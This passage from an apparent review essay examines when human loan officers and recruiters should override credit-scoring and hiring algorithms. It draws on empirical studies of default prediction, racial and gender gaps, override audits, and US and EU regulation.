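The same figures prompted officers to investigate further, and they spent 77 minutes on these applications, compared with 68 on others. The soft information they gathered predicted repayment slightly better than it did for other borrowers. A lender could therefore use a model to assess the recorded facts and have officers phone the borrowers whose figures look odd.

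The model's advantage over the officers did not come only from training on more loans. When Liu trained it only on loans from earlier months, it began to outperform the officers in the sixth month. Even models trained on a single officer's past loans outperformed the officers on average.

### A model against investors on Prosper

Fu, Huang and Singh (2020), in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, compared a model with investors on Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Borrowers posted requests, and investors offered at least $50 and named the lowest interest rate they would accept. Between March 2007 and October 2008, investors funded about 8% of 247,443 requests, and 32% of the funded loans defaulted. The investors risked their own money, so a conflict of interest with an employer cannot explain their mistakes.

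The model was trained on a random 60% of the funded loans and tested on the rest. It had less information than the investors, who could also read borrowers' self-descriptions and see their photos. Fu and colleagues used the interest rate on each loan, minus the rate on safe government debt, to measure how risky investors thought it was. The model's AUC was 0.741, against 0.678 for the investors. The investors' risk estimates largely matched the model's for safe loans. But as the model's predicted chance of default rose from 30% to 80%, the extra interest investors charged rose only from about 15 to 20 percentage points.

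For the same total investment, the loans the model rated safest earned up to 18 cents more per dollar than those investors rated safest. This comparison favors the model, because the loans investors considered safest also paid the least interest. Fu and colleagues also used Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method, in which the model removed loans from the riskiest investors' portfolios until they were as safe as those of more cautious investors. The reduced portfolios still earned more than the cautious investors' portfolios.

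The auction probably caused some of the investors' trouble with risky loans. Later bids could only lower the interest rate, so nobody could correct an investor who had been too optimistic, a problem loan officers don't face. Fu and colleagues also cite Iyer and co-authors, who found that Prosper investors predicted default 45% more accurately than borrowers' exact credit scores, which the investors could not see. Human judgement on Prosper was therefore more accurate than a standard score but less accurate than a better model, much as Liu's officers outperformed the linear model but not machine learning.

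### A car lender before and after credit scoring

A retrospective test cannot show what happens when a company starts using a model. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, studied a car finance company that adopted one in June 2001 and found that profits rose by about $1,000 per loan. These details come from a 2009 draft, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*.

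The company lent to people with low incomes or poor credit records, and its average loan was about $9,000. Before the company adopted credit scoring, dealership staff questioned applicants but did not check their credit histories, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 upfront. Afterwards, it used a score based on credit records to set the minimum upfront payment, which rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants. People with good scores could borrow more and choose from better cars.

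Among high-risk applicants, the share who bought a car fell by more than half, and the default rate among buyers fell from 70% to 62%. Profit per loan in this group rose by $1,205. It rose by $1,059 among low-risk applicants, mainly because they took out larger loans. Low-risk buyers paid $1,125 more for their cars than before, but the cars cost the company only $431 more, so some of the gain came from higher markups, which the company might have been able to charge without a score.

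The company also gained credit records it had never used before, so the higher profits don't show that its staff had misjudged the information they already had. Comparing dealerships could help show whether they had. If some dealerships had been better than others at judging borrowers, a shared score should have narrowed the gap in their profits. The 2009 draft reported little sign of that, but *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* reports that the gap narrowed and that scoring may have replaced local knowledge of varying quality.

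### Automated car loans during the pandemic

All these tests compare people with models in fairly similar conditions. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studies what happened when conditions changed suddenly, using US new-car loans issued between 2018 and 2022. The data come from lenders' public reports on loans they packaged for investors, which record whether software or a person approved each loan.

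Comparing default rates on loans approved by software and by people would be unfair, because software approves the straightforward applications and passes the rest to people. But the chance of an automated decision jumped at a credit score of 720 at Nissan's finance company, and at 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's. A Nissan borrower with a score of 721 is almost identical to one with 719 but is more likely to get an automated decision. If defaults also jump at that score, automation may be the reason.

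On average, the share of automated decisions rose by about 8.5 percentage points at these scores. Dividing the jump in defaults by the jump in automation gives the estimated effect of automation. For example, if defaults rose by 0.34 points, the estimated effect would be 0.34/0.085 = 4 points.

Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human decisions. Afterwards, automated loans did much worse.

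| Time since the loan was made | Average default rate near the thresholds, 2018–2022 | Increase in defaults on automated loans relative to human-approved ones |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | 3.6 points |
| 24 months | 1.4% | 9.1 points |
| 36 months | 2.7% | 14.3 points |

The increases can be larger than the averages because they apply only to the roughly one in 12 borrowers for whom crossing the threshold changed who or what made the decision. Even so, 14.3 extra defaults per 100 of these borrowers would add about 1.2 percentage points to the default rate just above the threshold, a large change when the average is 2.7%. The method also multiplies any other small difference at the threshold by about 12, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

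Khoei's explanation is that the models had been trained on loans made in normal times and could not adjust until new defaults appeared in the data. Credit scores had also become misleading. Lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments under *forbearance* programmes and the government was sending out stimulus money, so people in financial trouble could keep good scores. An underwriter could allow for this, and could also consider whether an applicant's industry was laying people off.

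The loan terms fit this account. After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger and longer relative to those that people approved, which suggests that underwriters had become more cautious. The gap in defaults narrowed in the third year, as one would expect if lenders had updated their models. But Khoei did not observe the underwriters' reasoning. If the lenders had started offering larger loans to everyone above these scores, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, Khoei would have wrongly attributed the extra defaults to automation.

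The threshold results cover only two lenders and borrowers with fairly good credit. For a broader test, Khoei compared fully automated lenders with lenders that also used underwriters. Defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 points more at the fully automated lenders, mainly among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. This comparison is weaker because the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways that mattered during the pandemic. Lenders with underwriters moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people. Khoei suggests they had too few trained staff to move more, so a lender that wants people to take over in a crisis may have to employ them beforehand.

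These findings don't contradict Jansen and colleagues' experiment, in which a formula beat underwriters at another car lender, because the experiment's data ended before the pandemic.

### Online lenders in March 2020

A lender that no longer trusts its model can also stop lending. *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) uses data from a platform that connects small businesses with dozens of online lenders. In March 2020, applications were double those of a year earlier, but similar applicants' chance of receiving an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during the month.

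In that paper, they mainly blamed a lack of money. Lenders typically carried on as usual and then stopped almost completely, and those with the riskiest customers stopped first. Applicants whom these lenders had turned down were still getting offers from more cautious lenders, so fear about particular borrowers cannot explain most of the fall in lending. In a later version, published in the *Review of Finance* as *Models behaving badly* (2025), Ben-David and colleagues instead say the likely cause was the risk that models no longer worked in the new conditions.

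Both explanations may be partly right, but the evidence on timing and on which lenders stopped fits a shortage of money better. The data measure offers, not repayment, so they cannot show whether the models' predictions had become worse or whether loan officers would have made better decisions.

Some models stay accurate in a crisis. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used US credit score with a machine-learning model that used similar information. The score's AUC averaged about 0.85 but dropped noticeably in 2007–2009, while the model's stayed near 0.91, even though its training data was two years old. Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, in *How Do Machine Learning and Non-Traditional Data Affect Credit Scoring?*, also report that machine learning with non-traditional data performed better at a Chinese online lender, in a study that covered a sudden tightening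 of credit in 2017.

These results may differ from Khoei's because missed payments showed up in credit records in 2008, while forbearance hid many of them in 2020. AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, so a model with a steady AUC could still badly underestimate how many will default. A lender that kept the same cutoff would then approve too many borrowers. Neither study compared models with human decisions.

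### Whether models can learn soft information

If a model could use soft information, lenders would have less reason to allow overrides. At the Chinese lender, officers' soft information added at least 1.6 percentage points to profit, while the model's better use of hard information added 5.9 points to what officers achieved with both kinds. Liu also trained a model only on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information. That model gave more weight to recorded facts that correlated with what those officers had learned, and made better decisions than both the officers and the original model.

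Language models might capture more, because they can read officers' notes, descriptions of bank transactions and transcripts of interviews. Chen and colleagues' results for comments about family support hint that such text is useful, but the officers in that study had already gathered the information and acted on it. A language model can't use what a borrower would have said in a phone call that nobody made, unless the lender also uses the model to conduct the interview.

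A lender testing whether a language model can replace an underwriter's judgement has to compare the model's predictions with actual repayments, not just with the underwriter's decisions, because the underwriter may have been wrong. Retrospective tests are harder to run fairly with language models, which may have been trained on text written after the loans were made. A model might rate a restaurant's application from January 2020 lower because its training text described the lockdowns that followed. Officers may also write longer notes when they need to justify a weak case. The model may then learn to treat long notes as a sign of doubt, and it would lose that signal once the lender stopped employing officers to write them.

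## Evidence on race and gender gaps under discretion

A loan officer's note or a manager's impression can include information that a model lacks, but it can also reflect the applicant's race or sex. Gaps remain, however, even when software makes the decisions. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 personal loans issued in 2019 through a US online platform whose software made every approval and pricing decision. The loans earned 7.7% a year from Black borrowers, compared with 8.3–8.8% from white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and 8.3% from men, compared with 9.1% from women. The researchers used the platform's data to build a risk model that ignored race and gender. It underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. If the platform's own model made the same errors, women were paying more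 than their risk justified. The question about discretion is therefore whether people widen or narrow the gaps that a score would leave.

### What each kind of gap can show

An approval gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates for loans or jobs. The gap alone isn't enough to establish why the rates differ, because the groups may differ in credit history or experience.

A gap among applicants with equal scores is more informative about overrides. If underwriters approve 40% of white applicants with a certain score and 30% of Black applicants with the same score, the score cannot explain the difference. But the underwriters may have seen relevant facts that the score leaves out. Treating applicants with the same score equally may still be unfair, since the score may be wrong about one group.

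Comparing how marginal applicants from different groups later perform can show whether reviewers hold those groups to different standards. If the weakest immigrant applicants a lender approves turn out more profitable than the weakest native-born applicants it approves, the lender has held immigrants to a higher standard. The cause might be prejudice, a mistaken belief or a badly designed bonus.

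Average performance is a poor test of whether a decision-maker held two groups to the same standard. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Half of its white borrowers have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 9%, so 5.5% of them default. All of its Black borrowers have a risk of 9%, so 9% of them default. The lender appears to have been more lenient towards Black applicants, although it applied the same standard to everyone.

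### Mortgage lenders and automated recommendations

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared lenders' decisions on nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 with the recommendations of the Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and FHA systems. None of these systems may use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. The researchers count any recommendation other than acceptance as a denial, so their low-side overrides (approvals despite a recommended denial) include loans that a system only referred to an underwriter.

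The table shows how much more often each group received a denial than white applicants did, in percentage points.

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended denials, all applicants | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Lenders' denials, all applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' denials, same recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders' denials, same recommendation, similar finances and same lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

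Lenders' decisions left the approval gap between Black and white applicants at about 9 percentage points, roughly what the systems' recommendations would have produced, because two effects offset each other. Lenders approved about 40% of the applicants the systems had not accepted, which helped Black applicants most because 14% of them were in that position, compared with 5% of white applicants. Lenders also refused about 7% of the applicants the systems had accepted. If lenders had overridden the systems at the same rates for every group, the gap would have been about 5 points, but differences in those rates added about 4 points.

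These overrides disadvantaged Black applicants. Even among applicants with similar finances, lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants the system had accepted, and more likely to approve white applicants it had not accepted.

Much of this gap need not be bias. Many lenders set stricter limits on debts or credit scores than the systems do. These limits, called *overlays*, apply to everyone but exclude Black applicants more often. Comparing people with similar finances at the same lender reduces the gap to 2 percentage points, and facts missing from the data, such as savings, may explain some of the rest. The systems, which are not given applicants' race, recommended denial 1.5 percentage points more often for Black applicants than for white applicants with similar recorded finances.

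The unexplained gap was also largest at lenders that were strict with white applicants, at 3.8 points in the strictest third of the 100 largest lenders and 0.7 points in the least strict third. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that strict rules about unrecorded facts explain part of the gap, so the 2 points overstate unequal treatment. That is plausible, although a lender that refuses more people also has more chances to treat them unequally. Even 2 points is far below the 8 that Munnell and co-authors found with similarly detailed records from the early 1990s.

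The explanation works less well for Asian applicants. The systems treated them almost exactly like white applicants with similar finances, but lenders refused them 1.4 percentage points more often. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or trouble verifying information. Those reasons may be genuine, but such problems also depend on how much help staff gave. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. An applicant who gets less help can end up with a weaker file before anyone considers an override.

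### Loan officers near their monthly targets

A higher estimate of unequal treatment comes from the timing of decisions. Loan officers often have monthly volume targets, which give them more reason to approve doubtful applications late in the month. In *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2023) used how decisions changed within the month to separate officers' behaviour from applicants' creditworthiness. According to Bhutta and colleagues, they found a 7-point gap between Black and white applicants' denial rates, before accounting for credit scores, debts or down payments, and attributed at least half of it to unequal treatment.

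If applicants are equally creditworthy throughout the month, a racial gap in approval rates that shrinks when loan officers need more loans must depend partly on the officers. This alone does not show bias, because the gap can also shrink when officers relax the same standard for everyone. Suppose 80% of white and 70% of Black applicants meet the usual standard, and 92% and 88% meet a looser one. Loosening the standard cuts the gap from 10 points to 4, even though officers treat both groups the same. To attribute the change to bias, researchers have to show that a looser common standard would not have had the same effect.

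The estimate of at least 3.5 points is hard to reconcile with Bhutta and colleagues' 2 points or less. Their much better data on applicants' finances make the lower figure more convincing for 2018 and 2019. But they take the recorded figures as correct, so they could miss bias in how staff documented an applicant's income. They compared the incomes that borrowers reported in the survey with those their lenders had recorded and found no sign that lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes, though the survey covered only people who got a mortgage.

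### Pandemic loans to Black-owned firms

During the pandemic, the US government's $806 billion Paycheck Protection Program let private lenders make federally guaranteed loans to small businesses. The lenders carried no credit risk but decided which firms to serve. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. In an earlier version, *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, they found that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than similar firms to have borrowed from an online lender. Black-owned firms were least likely to have borrowed from small and mid-sized banks.

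When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Differences in how firms applied, their banking relationships, performance and fraud rates could not fully explain the pattern. Because the loans were guaranteed, a banker could hardly justify turning a firm away by claiming to know it would not repay.

But Howell and colleagues find that, besides taking decisions away from people, automation made small loans worthwhile and let banks serve firms further away, which would have helped Black-owned firms even if no banker had been biased. The banks also chose when to automate. And because repayment hardly mattered to lenders, researchers cannot use the programme to test whether bankers' soft information was any good.

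Automation has not had the same effect everywhere. In the mortgage data, the unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was 1.9 points larger at online lenders than at others. Online lenders refused more applicants overall, so strict rules may explain the larger gap.

### Bias caused by examiners' bonuses

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2019), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues measured the performance of marginal applicants directly. They studied 45,507 first-time applications to a British lender that made loans averaging about £290 at annual rates of around 600%. The lender's branches assigned applicants by rotation to 254 examiners, who could approve or refuse anyone above a minimum credit score but could not change the loan terms. Immigrants went only to examiners from the same background.

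The researchers compared lenient and strict examiners to estimate the profit on marginal applicants. Marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender about £760 each over the long run, compared with £195 for marginal native-born applicants. Marginal older applicants earned it £348 more than marginal younger ones. Profits on marginal women and men did not differ significantly.

Comparing average borrowers would have given the wrong answer. On average, immigrants were only £102 more profitable than native-born borrowers, and older borrowers £88 more profitable than younger ones. The averages also suggested a bias against women that was absent among marginal borrowers.

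Dobbie and colleagues blame the bonus scheme, which rewarded examiners for the number of loans they made and penalised them for defaults in the first few months. Most of the lender's profit came later, when customers in good standing topped up their loans. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than others who were equally profitable in the long run, so an examiner protecting her bonus would turn more of them away. Prejudice is a less likely cause, since immigrants dealt with examiners from their own background.

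The examiners' choices fit this explanation. When they were stricter, early defaults fell, but so did long-run profits. Marginal immigrants were only 2.5 percentage points less likely than marginal native-born borrowers to default on the first loan, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanation is less certain for older applicants, who were 14.4 percentage points less likely to default than younger ones, when the default rate among all marginal borrowers was about 45%. That difference is not statistically significant either, but it is large enough that examiners may have held older applicants to a stricter standard even by the measure that affected examiners' pay.

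Replacing the examiners with a model trained to predict early default would reproduce their bias, because the model would have the same wrong target. The researchers estimate that a model trained on long-run profit would earn the lender over 30% more per applicant. This estimate uses the contraction method, so the model's results also benefit from the lenient examiners' screening. Higher profit for the lender doesn't show that the refused applicants would have been better off with such expensive loans.

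### Recruiters who consulted or skipped recommendations

There is evidence from hiring that people can narrow a gender gap left by an algorithm. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen an algorithm's list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can consult or skip. The CVs they see omit names, photos and gender. For the study, the researchers inferred gender from first names when candidates had not stated it.

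The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. A ratio of 0.70 in the table means that women with a CV in the database were 70% as likely as men to be chosen.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top picks, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Algorithm's top picks, where recruiters consulted the list | 0.71 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
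| Recruiters who consulted the list | 0.85 |

The increase from 0.71 to 0.85 is the most useful result because it compares the algorithm and the recruiters on the same vacancies. Part of the increase came from recruiters choosing among the recommended candidates, which raised the ratio to 0.79. The candidates recruiters then found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88.

The smaller difference between consulting and skipping the list is weaker evidence because recruiters chose whether to consult the list for each vacancy, partly based on how difficult the job looked and which industry it was in. The algorithm's picks included slightly more women for the vacancies where recruiters consulted the list, so some of the difference probably comes from the kind of job. (The paper's text gives the difference as 0.063, but its table implies 0.041.)

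All these figures are gaps in approvals, comparing the people chosen with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't prove that recruiters or the algorithm treated qualified women worse. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been trying to balance their lists, but that would have been difficult because they couldn't see gender. Jobindex also has no data on who was hired. Vacancies for which relatively more women were contacted did not get fewer positive replies.

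At the Fortune 500 company in *Hiring as Exploration*, recruiters interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants than one algorithm would have, but far fewer than another. Whether people narrow a gap therefore depends on which algorithm they are compared with.

### Equal shortlists and unequal hires

An employer might try to close a gender gap by requiring its algorithm to shortlist equal numbers of men and women, then letting the manager choose. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows why this can achieve little even if the manager is unbiased.

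Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, and both groups are equally good on average. If the algorithm must shortlist ten of each, it takes the best seventh of the men and the best third of the women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, she will hire the same people she would have hired without this rule, and about 30% of them will be women. If her ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, about half of the people she hires will be women.

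The researchers used 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies to estimate how closely the two rankings agree. They trained one model on the companies' screening decisions and another on managers' decisions after the first interview. The correlation between the models' scores averaged 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because CVs show technical skills more clearly.

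| Share who are women | Applicants | Shortlist | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs where women were a minority | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

In this model, the share of women falls from 50% of the shortlist to 36% of hires even though managers apply the same standard to everyone. An employer might mistake this drop for bias by its managers. The shortlisting rule still raises the share of women hired, but by less than the shortlist suggests. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting women and men whom the manager is likely to rate equally highly. In their simulations, this increased the number of women hired with little loss in quality.

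The finalists' figures are simulated. Real managers might react to such a rule, for example by assuming that women on the shortlist are less qualified. A gap in scores doesn't always lead to a gap in hiring. At the retail chain that Autor and Scarborough studied, testing left the racial mix of hires unchanged.

### Whether overrides help people with thin credit files

There is a good argument that discretion should narrow gaps in lending. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, largely because many have few past loans in their credit files. A loan officer with other information about these applicants therefore has more room to improve on their scores.

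Suppose a lender breaks even at a default rate of 7%, and applicants just below its cutoff score default 10% of the time. Those with long credit histories all have a default risk close to 10%, so a loan officer has little reason to approve any of them. Among those with little credit history, half have a risk of 4% and half a risk of 16%. An officer who can tell these two groups apart could profitably approve the lower-risk one, while a rule based on the score would refuse both.

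Some loan officers seem to use discretion this way. At the German savings banks, officers relied on soft information mainly for customers with no credit history. Bhutta and colleagues also cite Frame and co-authors, who found that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application and get a mortgage when they had a minority loan officer. Those officers may have understood the applicants' circumstances better or given them more help.

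The broader evidence is less encouraging. In the US mortgage data, low-side overrides favoured white applicants, and the unexplained gap for Black applicants was widest at low credit scores, where one might have expected informed overrides to help. The systems also detected the most unrecorded risk at those scores. When the FHA stopped requiring manual review of borrowers with low scores and heavy debts, lending to low-score borrowers rose with no detectable increase in delinquency. The British examiners had information about each applicant and wide discretion, but their bonuses gave them a reason to avoid anyone likely to miss an early payment.

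None of this evidence directly tests discretion for people with the thinnest credit files, because Bhutta and colleagues excluded applicants without a valid credit score. A lender could test this by including such people among the refused applicants it approves at random. If those its officers would have approved repaid no better than the rest, the lender should collect more data, such as rent payments, rather than rely on officers' impressions.

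## How firms and regulators limit overrides

Firms that allow overrides usually restrict how many their staff may make, who may make them and on what grounds. Each restriction reduces a particular kind of error but may also block some good decisions or tempt staff to evade it.

### Common limits and their costs

A *cap* sets the largest share of applicants for whom staff may depart from the score. Banks generally have caps for both low-side and high-side overrides, according to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a 2021 handbook for bank examiners. The United Arab Emirates' central bank (CBUAE) requires limits on the number and size of overrides. A cap limits the damage when officers override too often because of bias, sales targets or overconfidence, but it applies equally to good and bad overrides. Suppose 300 applicants score below the cutoff and officers may approve 5% of them, or 15. If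 25 of them deserve a loan, officers have to turn 10 of those away. If only 5 do, officers can still make 10 bad loans. A cap also treats applicants just below the cutoff the same as those far below it, unlike Frankel's minimum average score.

*Reason codes* require an officer to choose an explanation for each override from a list. They discourage careless decisions and favours that are hard to justify, and they let the lender check later which reasons were good ones. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* advises lenders to remove vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". However, some soft information fits no code, and officers soon learn which codes nobody questions.

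A *second sign-off* requires another person to agree before the override takes effect. Under the Emirati rules, this person comes from the bank's risk management staff, who have less reason than sales staff to want the loan approved. A second person may catch both favours and honest mistakes, but the applicant waits longer, and a reviewer who has never met the applicant may give too little weight to what the officer knows. If only approvals need a second signature, officers have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants, because refusing is less work.

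Many banks tie an officer's authority to the size of the loan. This limits the loss from any one mistake, but it also moves decisions on the largest loans further from the person who knows the borrower. A lender could instead give more freedom to officers with good track records, but those records take a long time to build. If an officer makes 50 low-side overrides a year and her true default rate is 8%, she could easily have anywhere from one to eight defaults by chance, so an officer with two defaults may just have been luckier than a colleague with six.

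*Locked input fields* make it harder for officers to manipulate a score by changing its inputs. Either only someone else can change an income or debt figure once an officer has entered it, or the figure comes directly from a payroll or credit bureau record. This would have hindered the officer at the European bank who scored one application five times in 13 minutes. Locking also slows down honest corrections, and an officer can still choose a favourable figure before entering it. A cheaper option is to leave the fields open and keep every version. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to monitor cases where staff altered inputs, left out variables or overruled a model's rating.

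### Auditing a year of overrides

A lender has to compare the outcomes of its overrides with those of other loans to learn whether the overrides were good decisions, because none of these limits measures that. The comparison takes staff time and at least a year of repayment records.

An audit of overrides starts by counting them. In a sample report in the OCC handbook, where the cutoff appears to be 650, officers refused 110 of the 1,160 applicants who scored at or above it, a high-side override rate of 9.5%. They approved 72 of the 572 who scored below it, a low-side rate of 12.6%. According to the handbook, banks typically break down override results by reason, sales channel, score band and the analyst who approved the credit.

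To see how overrides performed, the OCC suggests comparing low-side overrides (approvals of applicants who scored below the cutoff) with loans in the lowest score band above it. According to its handbook, the best overrides just below the cutoff should in theory do better than loans just above it, presumably because an officer had a particular reason to approve each one. In the handbook's example, 8% of the 60 loans to borrowers who scored 625–649 went bad, compared with 5% of the 400 loans to those who scored 650–674. The overrides did worse, but the difference could be due to chance, since 8% of 60 is only about five loans and a true rate of 5% would produce five or more bad loans nearly one time in five.

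This comparison works best if the lender has set its cutoff where loans just break even. The default rate on loans just above the cutoff then shows roughly how much default the lender can afford, but the comparison does not measure the officers' skill.

A breakdown by reason is often more useful than the overall rate. In this invented example, the lender follows each loan for the same length of time:

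| Loans | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cutoff | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| All low-side overrides | 350 | 28 | 8.0% |
| Reason: documented one-off event | 120 | 5 | 4.2% |
| Reason: long-standing customer | 150 | 12 | 8.0% |
| Reason: "other" | 80 | 11 | 13.8% |

The overrides seem to perform poorly as a group, but most of the excess defaults come from those labelled "other". If the true default rate for these loans were 6%, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing 11 or more defaults. The lender has good reason to abolish that code, and should check whether one or two officers account for most of its use. The evidence in favour of overrides for documented one-off events is weaker, since five defaults instead of the expected seven could easily be luck.

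Scoring models often predict repayment over two or three years, so a lender that waited for full results could leave a bad override practice in place for that long. The OCC handbook describes early checks at three, six and nine months, which compare loans with how older loans performed at the same age. The lender also has to keep the override label on each loan. The FDIC notes that banks often keep these labels after the condition that triggered them is gone, and asks examiners whether dropping them distorts the results. For example, if a bank removed the label whenever a borrower's score recovered, its overrides would look worse than they were.

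High-side overrides, in which a lender rejects an applicant whose score meets the cutoff, leave no repayment record to audit. When a lender makes many of them, FICO suggests approving a small portion of these applicants to see how well they repay.

### US supervisory guidance in 2026

US bank supervisors now give banks less guidance on overrides than they did a year ago. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The old guidance, which dated from 2011 and which the FDIC adopted in 2017, told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. It also said a model often needs revision if staff override it frequently or if their overrides consistently improve its results.

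The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that recommends loan decisions. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

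Examiners' handbooks still contain more detailed advice. The OCC still listed its credit card handbook in July 2026, although the handbook cites both of the withdrawn bulletins. The FDIC's manual dates from 2007, and the FDIC's *Credit Card Lending* names it as examiners' main reference for credit card banks. In the manual, the FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff, but it accepts a temporary rise while a bank gets used to a new scoring system. It also treats a complete lack of exceptions as a warning sign, because the bank's policy may be too vague to break.

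Neither handbook sets a maximum rate in its advice on overrides. An undated answer on the trade website BankersOnline says that OCC examiners were rumoured to look for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, but that this was not in their written procedures. The overall override rate in the OCC's sample report is 10.5%.

The Emirati rules go further than the American guidance did. Under them, a model that staff override often and by large amounts is unfit for purpose, and the bank must recalibrate or replace it. This makes sense if officers keep correcting the same mistake, but if they are adding different facts about each borrower, a new model built from the same data will need just as many overrides.

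### The Deposit Guaranty case

The OCC handbook warns that excessive overrides may indicate a violation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending.

The best-known example is Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Jackson, Mississippi. After a referral from the OCC, the Justice Department concluded that loan officers had discriminated when overriding applicants' credit scores. According to the department, the bank let branch officers reject people with passing scores and approve people with failing ones, and the officers applied their criteria inconsistently. In September 1999, the department filed a complaint and a settlement on the same day, covering African-Americans who had applied for home improvement loans between January 1995 and April 1998.

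From 1995 to 1997, the bank refused 32% of 2,597 African-American applicants and 8.9% of 5,513 white applicants, according to American Banker's *Fair-Lending Suit Will Cost Tenn. Banking Company $3M*. Those figures don't show how much of the gap came from overrides, because they don't compare applicants with similar scores. The case settled immediately, so no court tested the evidence.

First American, the Tennessee company that had taken over the bank, moved its home loan applications to a central office and let only a few senior managers override a score. This makes it easier to treat applicants consistently, but it also means that no one who has met the applicants makes the decision.

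Federal pressure on lenders has since weakened. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes the *disparate impact* test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed one group, even unintentionally. One such policy might be approving low scorers only if they already bank with the lender. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An email about an applicant's race would count, but a statistical gap in overrides might not. The OCC has also postponed fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

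Treating similar applicants differently because of race is still illegal, which is what the government accused Deposit Guaranty of doing. The Justice Department's *Complaint* also relied on the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule doesn't change. So lenders still have good reason to record why they made each override.

### Meaningful human involvement in Europe

In Europe, a lender can face legal trouble if its staff override the algorithm too rarely. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

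On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, after a lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Giving staff the right to override a score may therefore offer little protection if they almost always follow it.

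The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires firms that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

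Reviewers should follow a good model most of the time, so a low override rate doesn't prove that human review is a formality. A lender could test its reviewers by adding a few old applications with deliberately wrong recommendations to their queue and counting how many errors they catch.

It might also direct reviewers' attention to the cases where the model is least certain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine two ways of doing this under UK law. The system can hide an uncertain prediction and leave the reviewer to decide alone, or show it with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

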